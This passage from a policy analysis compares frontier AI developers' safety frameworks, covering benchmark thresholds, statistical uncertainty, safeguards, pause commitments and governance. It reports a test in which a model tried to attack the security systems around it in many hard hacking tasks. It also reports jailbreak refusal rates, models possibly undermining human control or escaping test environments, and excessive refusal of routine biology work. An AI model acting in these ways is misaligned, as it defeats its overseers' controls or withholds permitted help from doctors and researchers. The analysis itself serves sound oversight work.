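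In the August 2025 version, xAI dropped all six of those limits. It still listed most of the benchmarks as measurements but attached no figures to them. The only limits in this version were the two deployment conditions that METR quotes. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, drawn from an internal set that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. It also had to meet the MASK limit, which kept the draft's example figure. xAI set no limit for cyberattacks. It reported that outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks, and it relied on training the models to refuse clearly criminal requests.

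xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, kept both limits and replaced the company's own definition of catastrophic harm with SB 53's. It also contains the exception for models whose benefits outweigh the risk on a particular benchmark.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, omits both limits and gives no figure for catastrophic harm. xAI now reviews unpublished "risk tiers" for each kind of risk and makes a final decision that reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company cites the EU's code of practice, which requires measurable tiers, so it may well have private numbers.

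The new text is firmer in other ways. xAI promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. METR found no commitment to halt development in the August 2025 version, but the new promise probably is one. xAI has also added harmful manipulation to its list of risks and completely changed its assessment of hacking, now writing that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help. In less than 18 months, xAI went from a draft with many numbers and a loose commitment to a text with a broader commitment and no numbers, which makes it harder to tell whether the next Grok model passes.

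### What a score is good for

The best argument for scores is that they limit what a company can say after testing a model. If xAI publishes a limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted queries and a model answers 1 in 10, the company has to hold the model back, fix it, or explain publicly why it is breaking its own rule. If the threshold instead relies on a word like "meaningful", the company can decide what the word covers after seeing the results. Outsiders can also run a public benchmark such as MASK and compare their results with the company's.

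This protection ends if the company removes the limit. xAI still reports MASK results. In its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published on August 12, it corrected the MASK result and several others five days after release. By then, however, its framework no longer contained a MASK limit to compare the corrected figure against.

Benchmark scores also become less informative as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed such tests at RAND using item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates how difficult each question is and how able each model is. They found that many of the tasks no longer give useful information. A subset of difficult tasks still distinguishes between models, and recent models have made most of their gains there. Every leading model may now exceed a limit based on the overall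 score of an old benchmark. Benchmark limits could still work if a company based them on the difficult tasks alone and replaced those tasks as models improve.

A company can also train for a test, on purpose or by accident. Public questions leak into training data, which is one reason to prefer a private set like xAI's, but outsiders can't check results from a private set. xAI's set may also cover the same topics as the company's filters, because SecureBio helped build the set and helped xAI identify the steps in weapons-making that the filters are designed to block. If so, a low answer rate mostly shows that the filters work on the topics they were built for.

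The 1-in-20 limit measures how often a model answers, so a model with expert knowledge passes if it reliably declines. This is useful for judging a chatbot that only xAI controls, but it doesn't help if someone steals the weights and trains the refusals away, or finds a phrasing that gets past them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports safety behavior and dangerous capabilities separately, but the two limits the company adopted in 2025 covered only behavior, not capability.

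A maximum answer rate for restricted questions also rewards excessive refusal, because a model that refused every biology question would get a perfect score of zero. SpaceXAI, as xAI now also calls itself, has since written that refusing routine biological work is as serious a risk as helping someone with malicious intent, because it holds back doctors and the people who monitor outbreaks. xAI's question set also included harmless questions, so the company could have set a minimum answer rate for them, but it published only the maximum for restricted ones.

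### How much a percentage can prove

Even a clear limit needs a rule about statistical uncertainty. In a hypothetical test with a limit of 5 percent, a model that gives harmful answers to 8 of 200 restricted questions, or 4 percent, seems to pass.

But the 200 questions are only a sample of what people might ask. If they are a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2 percent to about 8 percent, using the Wilson method, which works better than the textbook formula for small percentages. The model met the 5 percent limit on these questions, but its true rate could be well below or well above 5 percent, so the result doesn't show that the model meets the limit in general.

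A model that should fail can pass by chance. If its true rate of harmful answers is 6 percent, it would give 9 or fewer on a test of 200 questions, and so pass, about 23 percent of the time. A company that made small changes and retested after each one would soon pass by luck.

The company could fix this by asking more questions, though at an observed rate of 4 percent it would need about 1,800 before the whole interval fell below 5 percent. Or it could keep the 200 questions and allow at most three harmful answers, which would put the top of the interval under the limit. xAI's framework did not specify the number of questions or whether the 1-in-20 limit applied to the measured rate or to the top of the interval.

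The success rate per question is a poor guide to how likely a determined person is to get an answer, because attackers rephrase and try again. If every rephrasing had an independent 4 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and some questions may stay blocked however often a person asks, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

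### OpenAI's finding on Astra

The most important use of a qualitative threshold so far is OpenAI's decision about Astra. OpenAI defines its Critical level for cyberattack without numbers, using words such as "many" and "hardened" to describe the systems a model must be able to attack. A skeptic could have expected the company to argue over those words for months while it continued training the model.

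According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It based this on a few days of internal test results and the opinions of experts, and announced it the next day, while testing was still going on. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

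The threshold worked because OpenAI acted on it while still in doubt. Under a literal reading, a model is at the Critical level if it *can* carry out such attacks. In early August OpenAI had not shown that Astra could, but it acted because it could not show that Astra couldn't. A company that waited for proof could have used the same wording to justify carrying on.

A fixed score would probably have done worse. The best model of 2024 had already exceeded the Cybench limit in xAI's draft, so by 2026 every leading model would have exceeded it, and it could not have singled out Astra. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), setting thresholds for hacking and judging whether a model has reached them "can be challenging".

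Still, this is only one case, and an unusual one, because OpenAI had strong reason to be careful about hacking after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's announcement contains no test scores. If the company had placed Astra at the High level instead, nobody outside it could have used the published threshold to show that the placement was wrong. The episode is good evidence that a company can apply a vague threshold cautiously, but it is only weak evidence that the threshold would restrain a company that didn't want to be cautious.

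### The figures Google DeepMind removed

A description can contain numbers without relying on a benchmark. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement by bringing about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and keeping this up for several months. This figure directly measures the acceleration OpenAI is worried about, but the company can confirm it only after it has happened. OpenAI calls it a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading indicator that has no number, a research agent better than any human scientist.

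Google DeepMind had figures of this kind in version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, and removed them in version 3.0 seven months later.

| Threshold | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A substantial increase in a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a "mass casualty event" | Help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Help with major cyberattacks | Costs fall by "an order of magnitude or more", compared with 2024 AI tools | Enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
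| Faster AI research | Progress speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024 | Progress speeds up substantially from "historical rates" |
| Automated AI research | The model can fully automate the research pipeline "at a competitive cost" | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

The change to the threshold for faster AI research is the most serious loss. "2x" was only an example, but together with fixed years it gave outsiders a standard to hold Google DeepMind to. The new wording, "historical rates", could mean the rates of 2020 or of last year, and if progress has been speeding up gradually, a comparison with last year will make each further step look small. Version 2.0 also counted any model that "can or has been used" to speed up research that much, whereas version 3.0 counts only a model that has already been used that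 way, so a model that could double the pace of research doesn't count until someone uses it to do so.

Other changes made the thresholds stricter or clearer. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind measured a model's help with major cyberattacks relative to the AI tools of 2024, so it could ignore any help those tools already gave. Version 3.0 uses a world without generative AI as the baseline, so more help counts. The new wording on automated research is easier to picture than the old "pipeline", at least for Google employees. A tenfold fall in costs was also an imperfect measure, because making a cheap attack ten times cheaper may matter less than making an impossible attack possible at a high cost.

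Google DeepMind did not restore the figures in version 3.1, published in April 2026, and added another undefined word. The new tracked level for weapons covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", and the critical level covers harm at severe scale. The glossary defines neither "significant" nor "severe". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the commentary on that version, welcomes the lower level but criticizes the failure to distinguish significant from severe harm, because the size of the harm is nearly all that separates the two thresholds.

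The same commentary calls the new tracked level for stealth "notably vague". A model reaches it when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that, without further precautions, the model could significantly undermine human control. The definition thus includes the caution that OpenAI showed over Astra. But Google DeepMind doesn't name the tests that would rule out the danger, so a reader can't tell whether a model below this level has passed a demanding test or an easy one.

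## What happens when a threshold is crossed

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it can attack a reasonably well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human guidance, but fails against the hardest targets. OpenAI would rate it High for cyberattack, one level below Critical. The other companies set different thresholds, and xAI keeps its risk tiers private, so assume that each company has decided the model needs stronger safeguards.

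The table shows what would follow if a threshold were crossed. Amazon's entries come from its 2025 text. Meta's come partly from its 2025 text, which it has since replaced.

| Developer | Safeguards | When | Test of adequacy | Must deployment stop? | Must development stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security controls, protection against misuse and against misalignment | Security during development, the rest before wide internal use or release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Yes, until they do | Only at Critical |
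| Google DeepMind | Security against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, protection against misuse | Misuse protection before external release | The company judges the remaining risk acceptable | Implied | Implied |
| Microsoft | "Further review and mitigations" | Before deployment | The company judges the risk sufficiently mitigated | Yes, if it cannot mitigate the risk | Yes, if it cannot mitigate the risk |
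| Amazon | "Appropriate safeguards" | Before public deployment | The company judges them adequate | Yes, until they are in place | No promise |
| Meta | A table of measures for each risk level | Before release | Risk reduced to moderate (2025) | Yes (2025) | Only at critical (2025) |
| xAI | Depends on unpublished tiers | Before each stage goes ahead | "An overall judgment" of the evidence | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable |

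### How OpenAI decides that safeguards are enough

OpenAI is the most specific about timing. Its security controls must meet a High standard while the model is still in development. Protection against malicious users must be ready before release, and protection against the model acting against its developers' wishes must be ready before large-scale use inside the company. Google DeepMind's misuse safeguards apply only to external releases, so its own engineers could use the same model without them.

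OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen in a particular deployment and chooses a safeguard for each. It then decides how to measure whether each safeguard works and what result would be good enough. It puts the findings and an assessment of the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report, and company leaders decide whether to release the model.

The weak point of OpenAI's framework is its standard that safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this "super vague", because it would be the right standard for a model at any level of danger. OpenAI doesn't publish how confident it has to be that a safeguard meets the standard, so one that stops nine out of ten skilled attackers might pass or fail.

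One example is Astra, the model OpenAI rated Critical in September. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none.

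These are large improvements, and OpenAI has filters and monitoring to catch some of what the model fails to refuse. But its announcement doesn't give the refusal rate below which it would have held Astra back, so a reader can't tell whether 91.5 percent was well above that rate or barely above it.

The other five companies publish less about the test a safeguard must pass. Google DeepMind comes closest to OpenAI because it prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Amazon promises that its development team "will apply appropriate safeguards", as METR quotes it, and lets the team decide which safeguards are appropriate.

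### Security measures and security levels

Amazon does much better on protecting model weights. In their review of the 2025 frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored its description of security measures at 74 percent, higher than any of the leading three, and scored those of xAI and Naver at zero. Much of what Amazon describes is the security of its cloud business, such as encryption, isolated computing environments and constant monitoring, and few AI developers have as much experience in this area.

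A list of measures is different from a required level of protection. A company can encrypt its model weights and require two forms of identification from every employee, and still lose the weights to an engineer who has legitimate access. To know whether the measures are enough, a reader needs to know which attackers they have to stop. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method assesses whether commitments are present, not how good they are. Amazon's 74 percent is therefore a score for how it describes its security, which may be better or worse in practice.

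Google DeepMind matches the security for each threshold to the attackers it should stop. It uses a RAND scale with five levels, which run from stopping amateurs to stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Its current standard for misuse risks covers insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to the third level. For the hypothetical model, this means that a criminal gang should fail to steal the weights but a determined intelligence agency might succeed. In the 2025 versions of its framework, though, Google DeepMind presented the levels as recommendations for the whole field, which is weaker than a promise to meet them.

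A security commitment also needs to describe its protective measures, not just name the attacker it is meant to stop. In August 2025, xAI said its security would keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information, but it described almost none of the measures behind that claim. In its 2025 text, Microsoft aimed to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders from compromising a high-risk model, and it gave examples of measures, including tighter limits on who could access the weights.

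OpenAI's voluntary framework mostly lists security principles, such as giving each person the least access they need. The commentary on that framework argues that nobody can judge a company's security from principles like these, and that OpenAI should discuss which attackers it plans to withstand and which it does not. OpenAI's compliance framework adds some concrete measures, including a requirement that more than one person approve access to unreleased weights.

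OpenAI's most exact published requirements are in neither framework. In August 2026, the company described network controls designed so that breaking into one workload, or one service that supports it, would not be enough to reach the internet. A tester could check whether the controls achieve this. OpenAI also expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority security alert is a false alarm. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

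These rules would constrain the hypothetical model's developers more than the phrase "High standard" does. But OpenAI announced them in a blog post and could relax them without revising its framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI has said it will add the new safeguards to the Preparedness Framework.

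### From "will" to silence

If the safeguards are not good enough, the company has to decide whether to stop. The table orders some of the published wording from firmest to weakest.

| Wording | Developer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "halt further development" | OpenAI | Any model at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| "will pause" | Microsoft | Development and deployment, if Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk |
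| "should only deploy" | Naver (2024) | Systems whose safeguards have proven effective |
| "strongly consider" | Anthropic | Pausing, outside two situations in which it commits to delay |
| "when necessary" | Nvidia | "Mechanisms to pause development" |
| "may" | Anthropic | Its freedom to pause whenever it sees fit |
| Nothing | Cohere, and Amazon on development | – |

Most companies are near the bottom of this scale for significant steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for these steps. Saying that it "may" pause doesn't commit a company to anything, since it could pause anyway.

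Even a firmly worded commitment depends on its condition. Microsoft "will pause" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, but Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient. A company determined to release the hypothetical model could call its safeguards sufficient, and the commitment to pause would not apply. The commitment is still useful, because an employee who thinks the safeguards are poor can cite it, and Microsoft would have to defend its judgment.

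OpenAI's condition for stopping is firmer because it has published a definition of Critical, but its condition for starting again is easier to meet. OpenAI requires a halt only "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. A company could write that specification within days, although OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development.

Something close to this happened with Astra. On August 7 OpenAI announced stricter security controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework uses the word "halt", though "slow" fairly describes what OpenAI did.

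OpenAI has a reasonable defense. In early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, so the halt may not strictly have applied. By the time it confirmed the rating on September 1, it had specified the controls, and it had restarted its largest paused training run four days earlier. On this reading, the clause has never required OpenAI to stop anything, though the company did delay expensive work.

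Still, OpenAI did stop reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI says this pause came after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in was probably a bigger cause than the framework. OpenAI was also late in updating the framework. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the text again before any model reached Critical, but it rated Astra under the April 2025 version.

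### How the promises to stop have weakened

Anthropic made the largest change. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, arguing that stopping alone would let the least careful developers set the pace.

The reasoning is plausible for a company near the front of the field. If Anthropic had stopped for a year in 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would very likely have carried on, and Anthropic would have had less money and fewer strong models for safety research. But a promise to pause can do some good before the company has to keep it. It gives the company a reason to build safeguards early, because it must stop if they aren't ready. It also sets a public example for governments and competitors, which Anthropic cannot do if it will pause only when its competitors do.

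Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay apply only if its competitors are well behind or have contained the risk, and neither is likely in a close race. The commitments also cover only models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, so they would not apply to the hypothetical cyber model.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the companies cited conditions that depend on competitors. Its reviewers described a "moving goalpost". The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change in version 3.0 and Google DeepMind reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

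The finding is easiest to confirm for Anthropic and Meta. Meta has dropped the words "stop development" from its sentence about critical-risk models. The case against OpenAI is weaker. Its framework still includes a halt, though one that is easier to end than in 2023, and a few weeks after the institute published its grades, OpenAI delayed training.

xAI moved in both directions. In its February 2025 draft it wrote that it "would" take steps against an imminent threat of serious harm, such as notifying law enforcement. By August this had become "may". The change matters because such a threat is the situation in which a company has the least excuse for waiting. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June 3, 2026, also found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. Four weeks later xAI's new framework took effect, with its promise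 to develop, release or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. That promise supplies the missing connection, though outsiders cannot see the tiers behind it.

Company leaders have become more willing to talk about pausing. The institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three wanted other well-resourced developers, including those in China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first or settled what would start or end a pause.

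### Judging risk against competitors

A marginal-risk clause lets a company judge its model against what competitors or existing tools already make possible. OpenAI's clause is the most carefully drafted. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first "rigorously" confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

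OpenAI also considers competitors when it assesses whether its safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. One factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards other developers use. OpenAI does not commit to announcing anything when it relies on this factor, so a competitor's weak safeguards could make OpenAI's own look sufficient without OpenAI ever invoking the clause.

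The other companies' provisions work differently:

- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its measures would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did.
- Anthropic allowed itself in version 2.2 to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Its current policy makes competitors central to the decision to delay.
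- Meta put the comparison into the threshold. Its change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" has made the comparison less important.

The case for such clauses is strongest for misuse, because once an equally capable model is free to download, refusals mostly burden honest users. OpenAI warns, for example, that Astra's safety checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense.

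The commentary on OpenAI's framework supports the clause, partly because it could make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Without such a clause, a company under pressure might quietly lower its standards and insist that nothing had changed. But the commentary also expresses doubt that OpenAI would stay more protective than its competitor.

The main objection is that each company's lower standard gives the next company an excuse to lower its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 60 percent of attempts at misuse, and another developer lowers its own rate from 95 percent to 65, which is still more protective than the first. A third company can now cite two poorly protected models and has a stronger case that its own makes little difference.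 If the first developer then improves to 95 percent, the second developer's model becomes the easier one to misuse until its safeguards catch up. In the second developer's position, OpenAI would have to raise its safeguards again, because it must stay more protective than the other developer, but it sets no deadline.

Confirming the facts about a competitor is also hard. A company can test the competitor's public model for dangerous abilities, but it sees little of the monitoring behind the model. It might assume that safeguards don't exist because it finds no public evidence of them, especially when that assumption would save it money.

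The argument for the clauses also covers only misuse, though the companies apply it to misalignment too. An attacker needs only one capable model, so a second adds little risk. But a misaligned model can cause harm without an attacker choosing it. If a competitor's model is liable to break out of its test environment, that doesn't make a company's own model safer, and two such models give two chances of an accident. OpenAI's clause covers High and Critical capabilities in general and doesn't separate the two kinds of risk, although its condition about overall risk might rule out the worst uses of the clause.

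Among the later adopters, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a model's abilities with what is already available when deciding whether it has crossed a threshold. If equally capable hacking tools were already public, Amazon could conclude that the hypothetical model had not reached Amazon's threshold, and the company's promise not to deploy without safeguards would not apply. xAI's 2025 exception for models whose benefits outweigh their risks is different because it would apply even if no competitor had a similar model.

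## Who decides and who can object

The companies that judge whether a safeguard is "adequate" or a risk "acceptable" would also profit from releasing the model. Their promises are therefore more credible if they name who makes these judgments and give someone else the right to dispute them.

In Stelling and colleagues' review of the 2025 texts, the companies scored much higher on explaining how they make decisions than on risk oversight. Ten of the twelve got at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. The median score was zero both for having an executive risk officer and for having a management committee on risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

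### Five roles

A decision about a dangerous model can involve five roles:

- The *assessor* tests the model and writes up how dangerous it is.
- The *decider* approves or refuses further training or release.
- The *adviser* reviews the assessment and can challenge the decider, but has no final say.
- The *internal auditor* is an employee outside the team under review who checks whether the process works and whether staff followed it.
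- The *board of directors* oversees the decider and can reverse a decision.

If one person holds two of these roles, the company loses a check. An executive who both approves releases and investigates complaints about them has a reason to find the complaints unfounded.

The table shows who holds each role. The Anthropic and OpenAI rows describe the texts now in force. The other rows are based on reviews by Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute, which covered 2025 texts. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Naver have revised their frameworks since then. A dash means the text contains little or nothing about the role.

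| Developer (date of text) | Assesses | Decides | Advises or challenges | Internal audit | Board of directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal experts | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Colleagues, and usually outside experts | Internal review, no auditor named | Hears of decisions, must approve some |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Preparedness team | "OpenAI Leadership" | Safety Advisory Group | – | Can reverse a decision |
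| Google DeepMind (2025) | – | "Appropriate governance function" | – | – | – |
| Microsoft (2025) | – | Designated senior executives | Chief Responsible AI Officer, duties unclear | Yes, through corporate audit | – |
| Amazon (2025) | Evaluation team | Senior leadership | – | – | – |
| Meta (2025) | Evaluation team | A leadership team, members not named | Review group, when needed | – | – |
| xAI (August 2025) | Risk owners | – | – | – | – |
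| G42 (2025) | – | Frontier AI Governance Board | The same body | Checks compliance | – |
| Nvidia (2025) | Risk-management teams | The same teams can "intervene" | Interviews with engineers | – | – |
| Naver (2025) | – | Board of directors or its risk committee | Future AI Center | – | Makes the decision itself |
| Cohere (2025) | – | Chief Scientist, by delegation from the CEO | – | – | – |

Magic is not in the table. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 10 percent for governance and credited it with little beyond an internal team that runs tests.

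### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic bases its main decisions on the Risk Report. The company's experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to train or release. Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree.

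The officer is a staff member who approves development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources, and rules on what the policy means. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the 2025 text whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. The duties listed in the current text suggest a decision-maker responsible for safety, not an independent critic. The role is still useful because a release needs approval from someone whose job is to carry out the policy. But because the officer shares responsibility for any bad decision, they are poorly placed to expose it.

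The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, sit above both of them. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. The newest trustee, appointed in July 2026, is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

Under the 2025 text, the chief executive and the officer had to share a deployment decision with the board and the trust before acting on it. They now share it "promptly" after approving a Risk Report. These reports don't accompany every new model, so the board and the trust might learn of a decision too late to stop a release.

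As an exception, the board and the trust must both approve the report if a comparison with competitors' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic has put its strongest check on the argument that would most tempt a company under commercial pressure. However, the officer interprets the policy, and so decides whether the comparison played a "major role".

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The policy still doesn't let the trust veto an ordinary release.

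Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. This may be an effective check, because a chief executive can manage what a small board hears but would find it hard to mislead 200 people who know how the models work.

### OpenAI's advisory group and its limits

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly than any other company. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the staff's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a deployment, running more tests or adding stronger protections. In 2025, it concluded that GPT-5 Thinking had reached the High threshold and needed safeguards before release.

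OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations or decide without the group taking part. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group.

One argument for letting leadership overrule its advisers is that someone has to be answerable for the decision. Another is that if a group of internal safety leaders could block any release, they would become the decision-makers and have nobody to advise them. OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent the group from blocking a decision by failing to reach a view.

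The power to decide without the group is harder to defend because it may leave no record of an objection. When leadership rejects a recommendation, the recommendation still exists, and a board member can ask why it was rejected. OpenAI could keep the power to decide alone for emergencies and still require leadership to tell the board about each use.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision "where necessary". Of the three leading developers, only OpenAI explicitly gives its board this power in its framework. This formal power is strong, but the board can use it only if it hears about a disputed decision in time.

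OpenAI's compliance framework makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk under the EU's rules, while the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Irish directors could keep a model out of Europe if the parent company wanted to release it there.

It is also unclear who now does the assessments at OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI reorganized its assessors without changing the text of its framework, so an outside reader could not have learned of the change from the framework.

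### Arrangements at the later adopters

If Amazon's testers find that a model has crossed a critical threshold, they must report this to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model. It is good that two of the three recipients don't run the product. But the senior vice president has an obvious interest in releasing it, and the passage that Stelling and colleagues quote doesn't specify who would prevail in a disagreement.

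Stelling and colleagues gave only Microsoft high marks for assigning ownership of risks. Microsoft delegates authority to designated senior executives, so a specific person is accountable if a safeguard fails. xAI also makes its risk owners responsible for reducing the risks they own, but in August 2025 it did not explain how it made deployment decisions or name anyone to advise on them. Risk owners also need staff to do the work, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

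At Meta, a leadership team can approve a release, halt it or ask for more testing. Research and product teams review the test results first, and a group from several disciplines joins them when needed. Meta did not name the leadership team's members in 2025, so the team could have consisted entirely of executives with products to launch.

G42 names its decision-makers. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them is responsible for sales or product launches. The board receives the results of capability tests at least every six months. Stelling and colleagues count it as the only dedicated management committee on risk at any of the twelve companies.

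G42's "board" is a committee of executives, not a board of directors, so it cannot oversee management from outside. At Naver, the board of directors or its risk committee makes the final decision. Those directors are further from the product than executives would be, but nobody above them can reverse a mistake.

Only Microsoft, G42 and Anthropic scored more than 10 percent for internal audit. Microsoft's only provision is a statement that its framework falls under the company's wider governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". G42 promises independent internal audits of its compliance with its policy. A compliance audit can confirm that G42's Governance Board met and received its reports, but judging the quality of the tests in those reports takes a different kind of audit, which neither Microsoft nor G42 clearly promises. Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of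 how it implements its policy, but doesn't specify who carries them out or how independent they are.

### The governance scores

METR counted accountability as present in all twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored governance in frameworks of the same generation at between 7 and 49 percent.

| Developer | Governance score, 2025 texts | One of its best-scored provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | Channels for staff to report breaches |
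| G42 | 38% | Management risk committee |
| OpenAI | 35% | Advisory group |
| Microsoft | 25% | Public description of its governance |
| Nvidia | 23% | Safety drills |
| Amazon | 21% | Process for deciding on deployment |
| Naver | 18% | Final decision by the board |
| xAI | 16% | Whistleblower protection |
| Meta | 15% | Process for deciding on deployment |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | Tracking of risks |
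| Magic | 10% | Process for deciding on deployment |
| Cohere | 7% | Disclosure of the risks it covers |

The leading three companies average 32 percent and the other nine average 19, but the leaders' average is high only because of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind comes tenth of twelve, behind seven companies that published later, so publishing early and building strong models evidently don't guarantee that a company will explain who is in charge.

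G42's second place warrants some caution because SaferAI, which produced the scores, also helped G42 draft its framework. Stelling and colleagues add that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, for example, may never have to block a release worth billions of dollars.

Low governance scores are easier to fix than low scores in other parts of the frameworks. A company that adopted the best governance provisions found among the twelve would score 75 percent, while doing the same for risk analysis and evaluation would yield 39 percent. AI companies can copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have had for decades, but methods for estimating the risk from a new model are still immature.

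### What Google DeepMind removed

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three bodies that might review and approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced these names with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

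The old wording gave the councils only as examples and joined them with "and/or", so Google DeepMind never promised that any particular one would approve a particular plan. The names were still useful, because a journalist or regulator could ask whether the AGI Safety Council had reviewed a model, and an employee with doubts knew which body to approach. Readers could also see that one of the three belonged to Google as a whole and not to the laboratory that built the models. Under the new wording, Google DeepMind could move the review from a safety council to a committee of product managers without revising its framework.

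Google DeepMind's councils may well still exist and do the same work, but outsiders have lost a way to check. In its July 2026 index, published after version 3.1, the Future of Life Institute reported that it "remains unclear" which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives.

Stelling and colleagues put Meta and xAI slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C- for governance and accountability in that index, ahead of Meta's D+ and xAI's F. The results are compatible because the institute also grades a company's legal structure and whistleblowing record, while Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks.

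### How staff can report a breach

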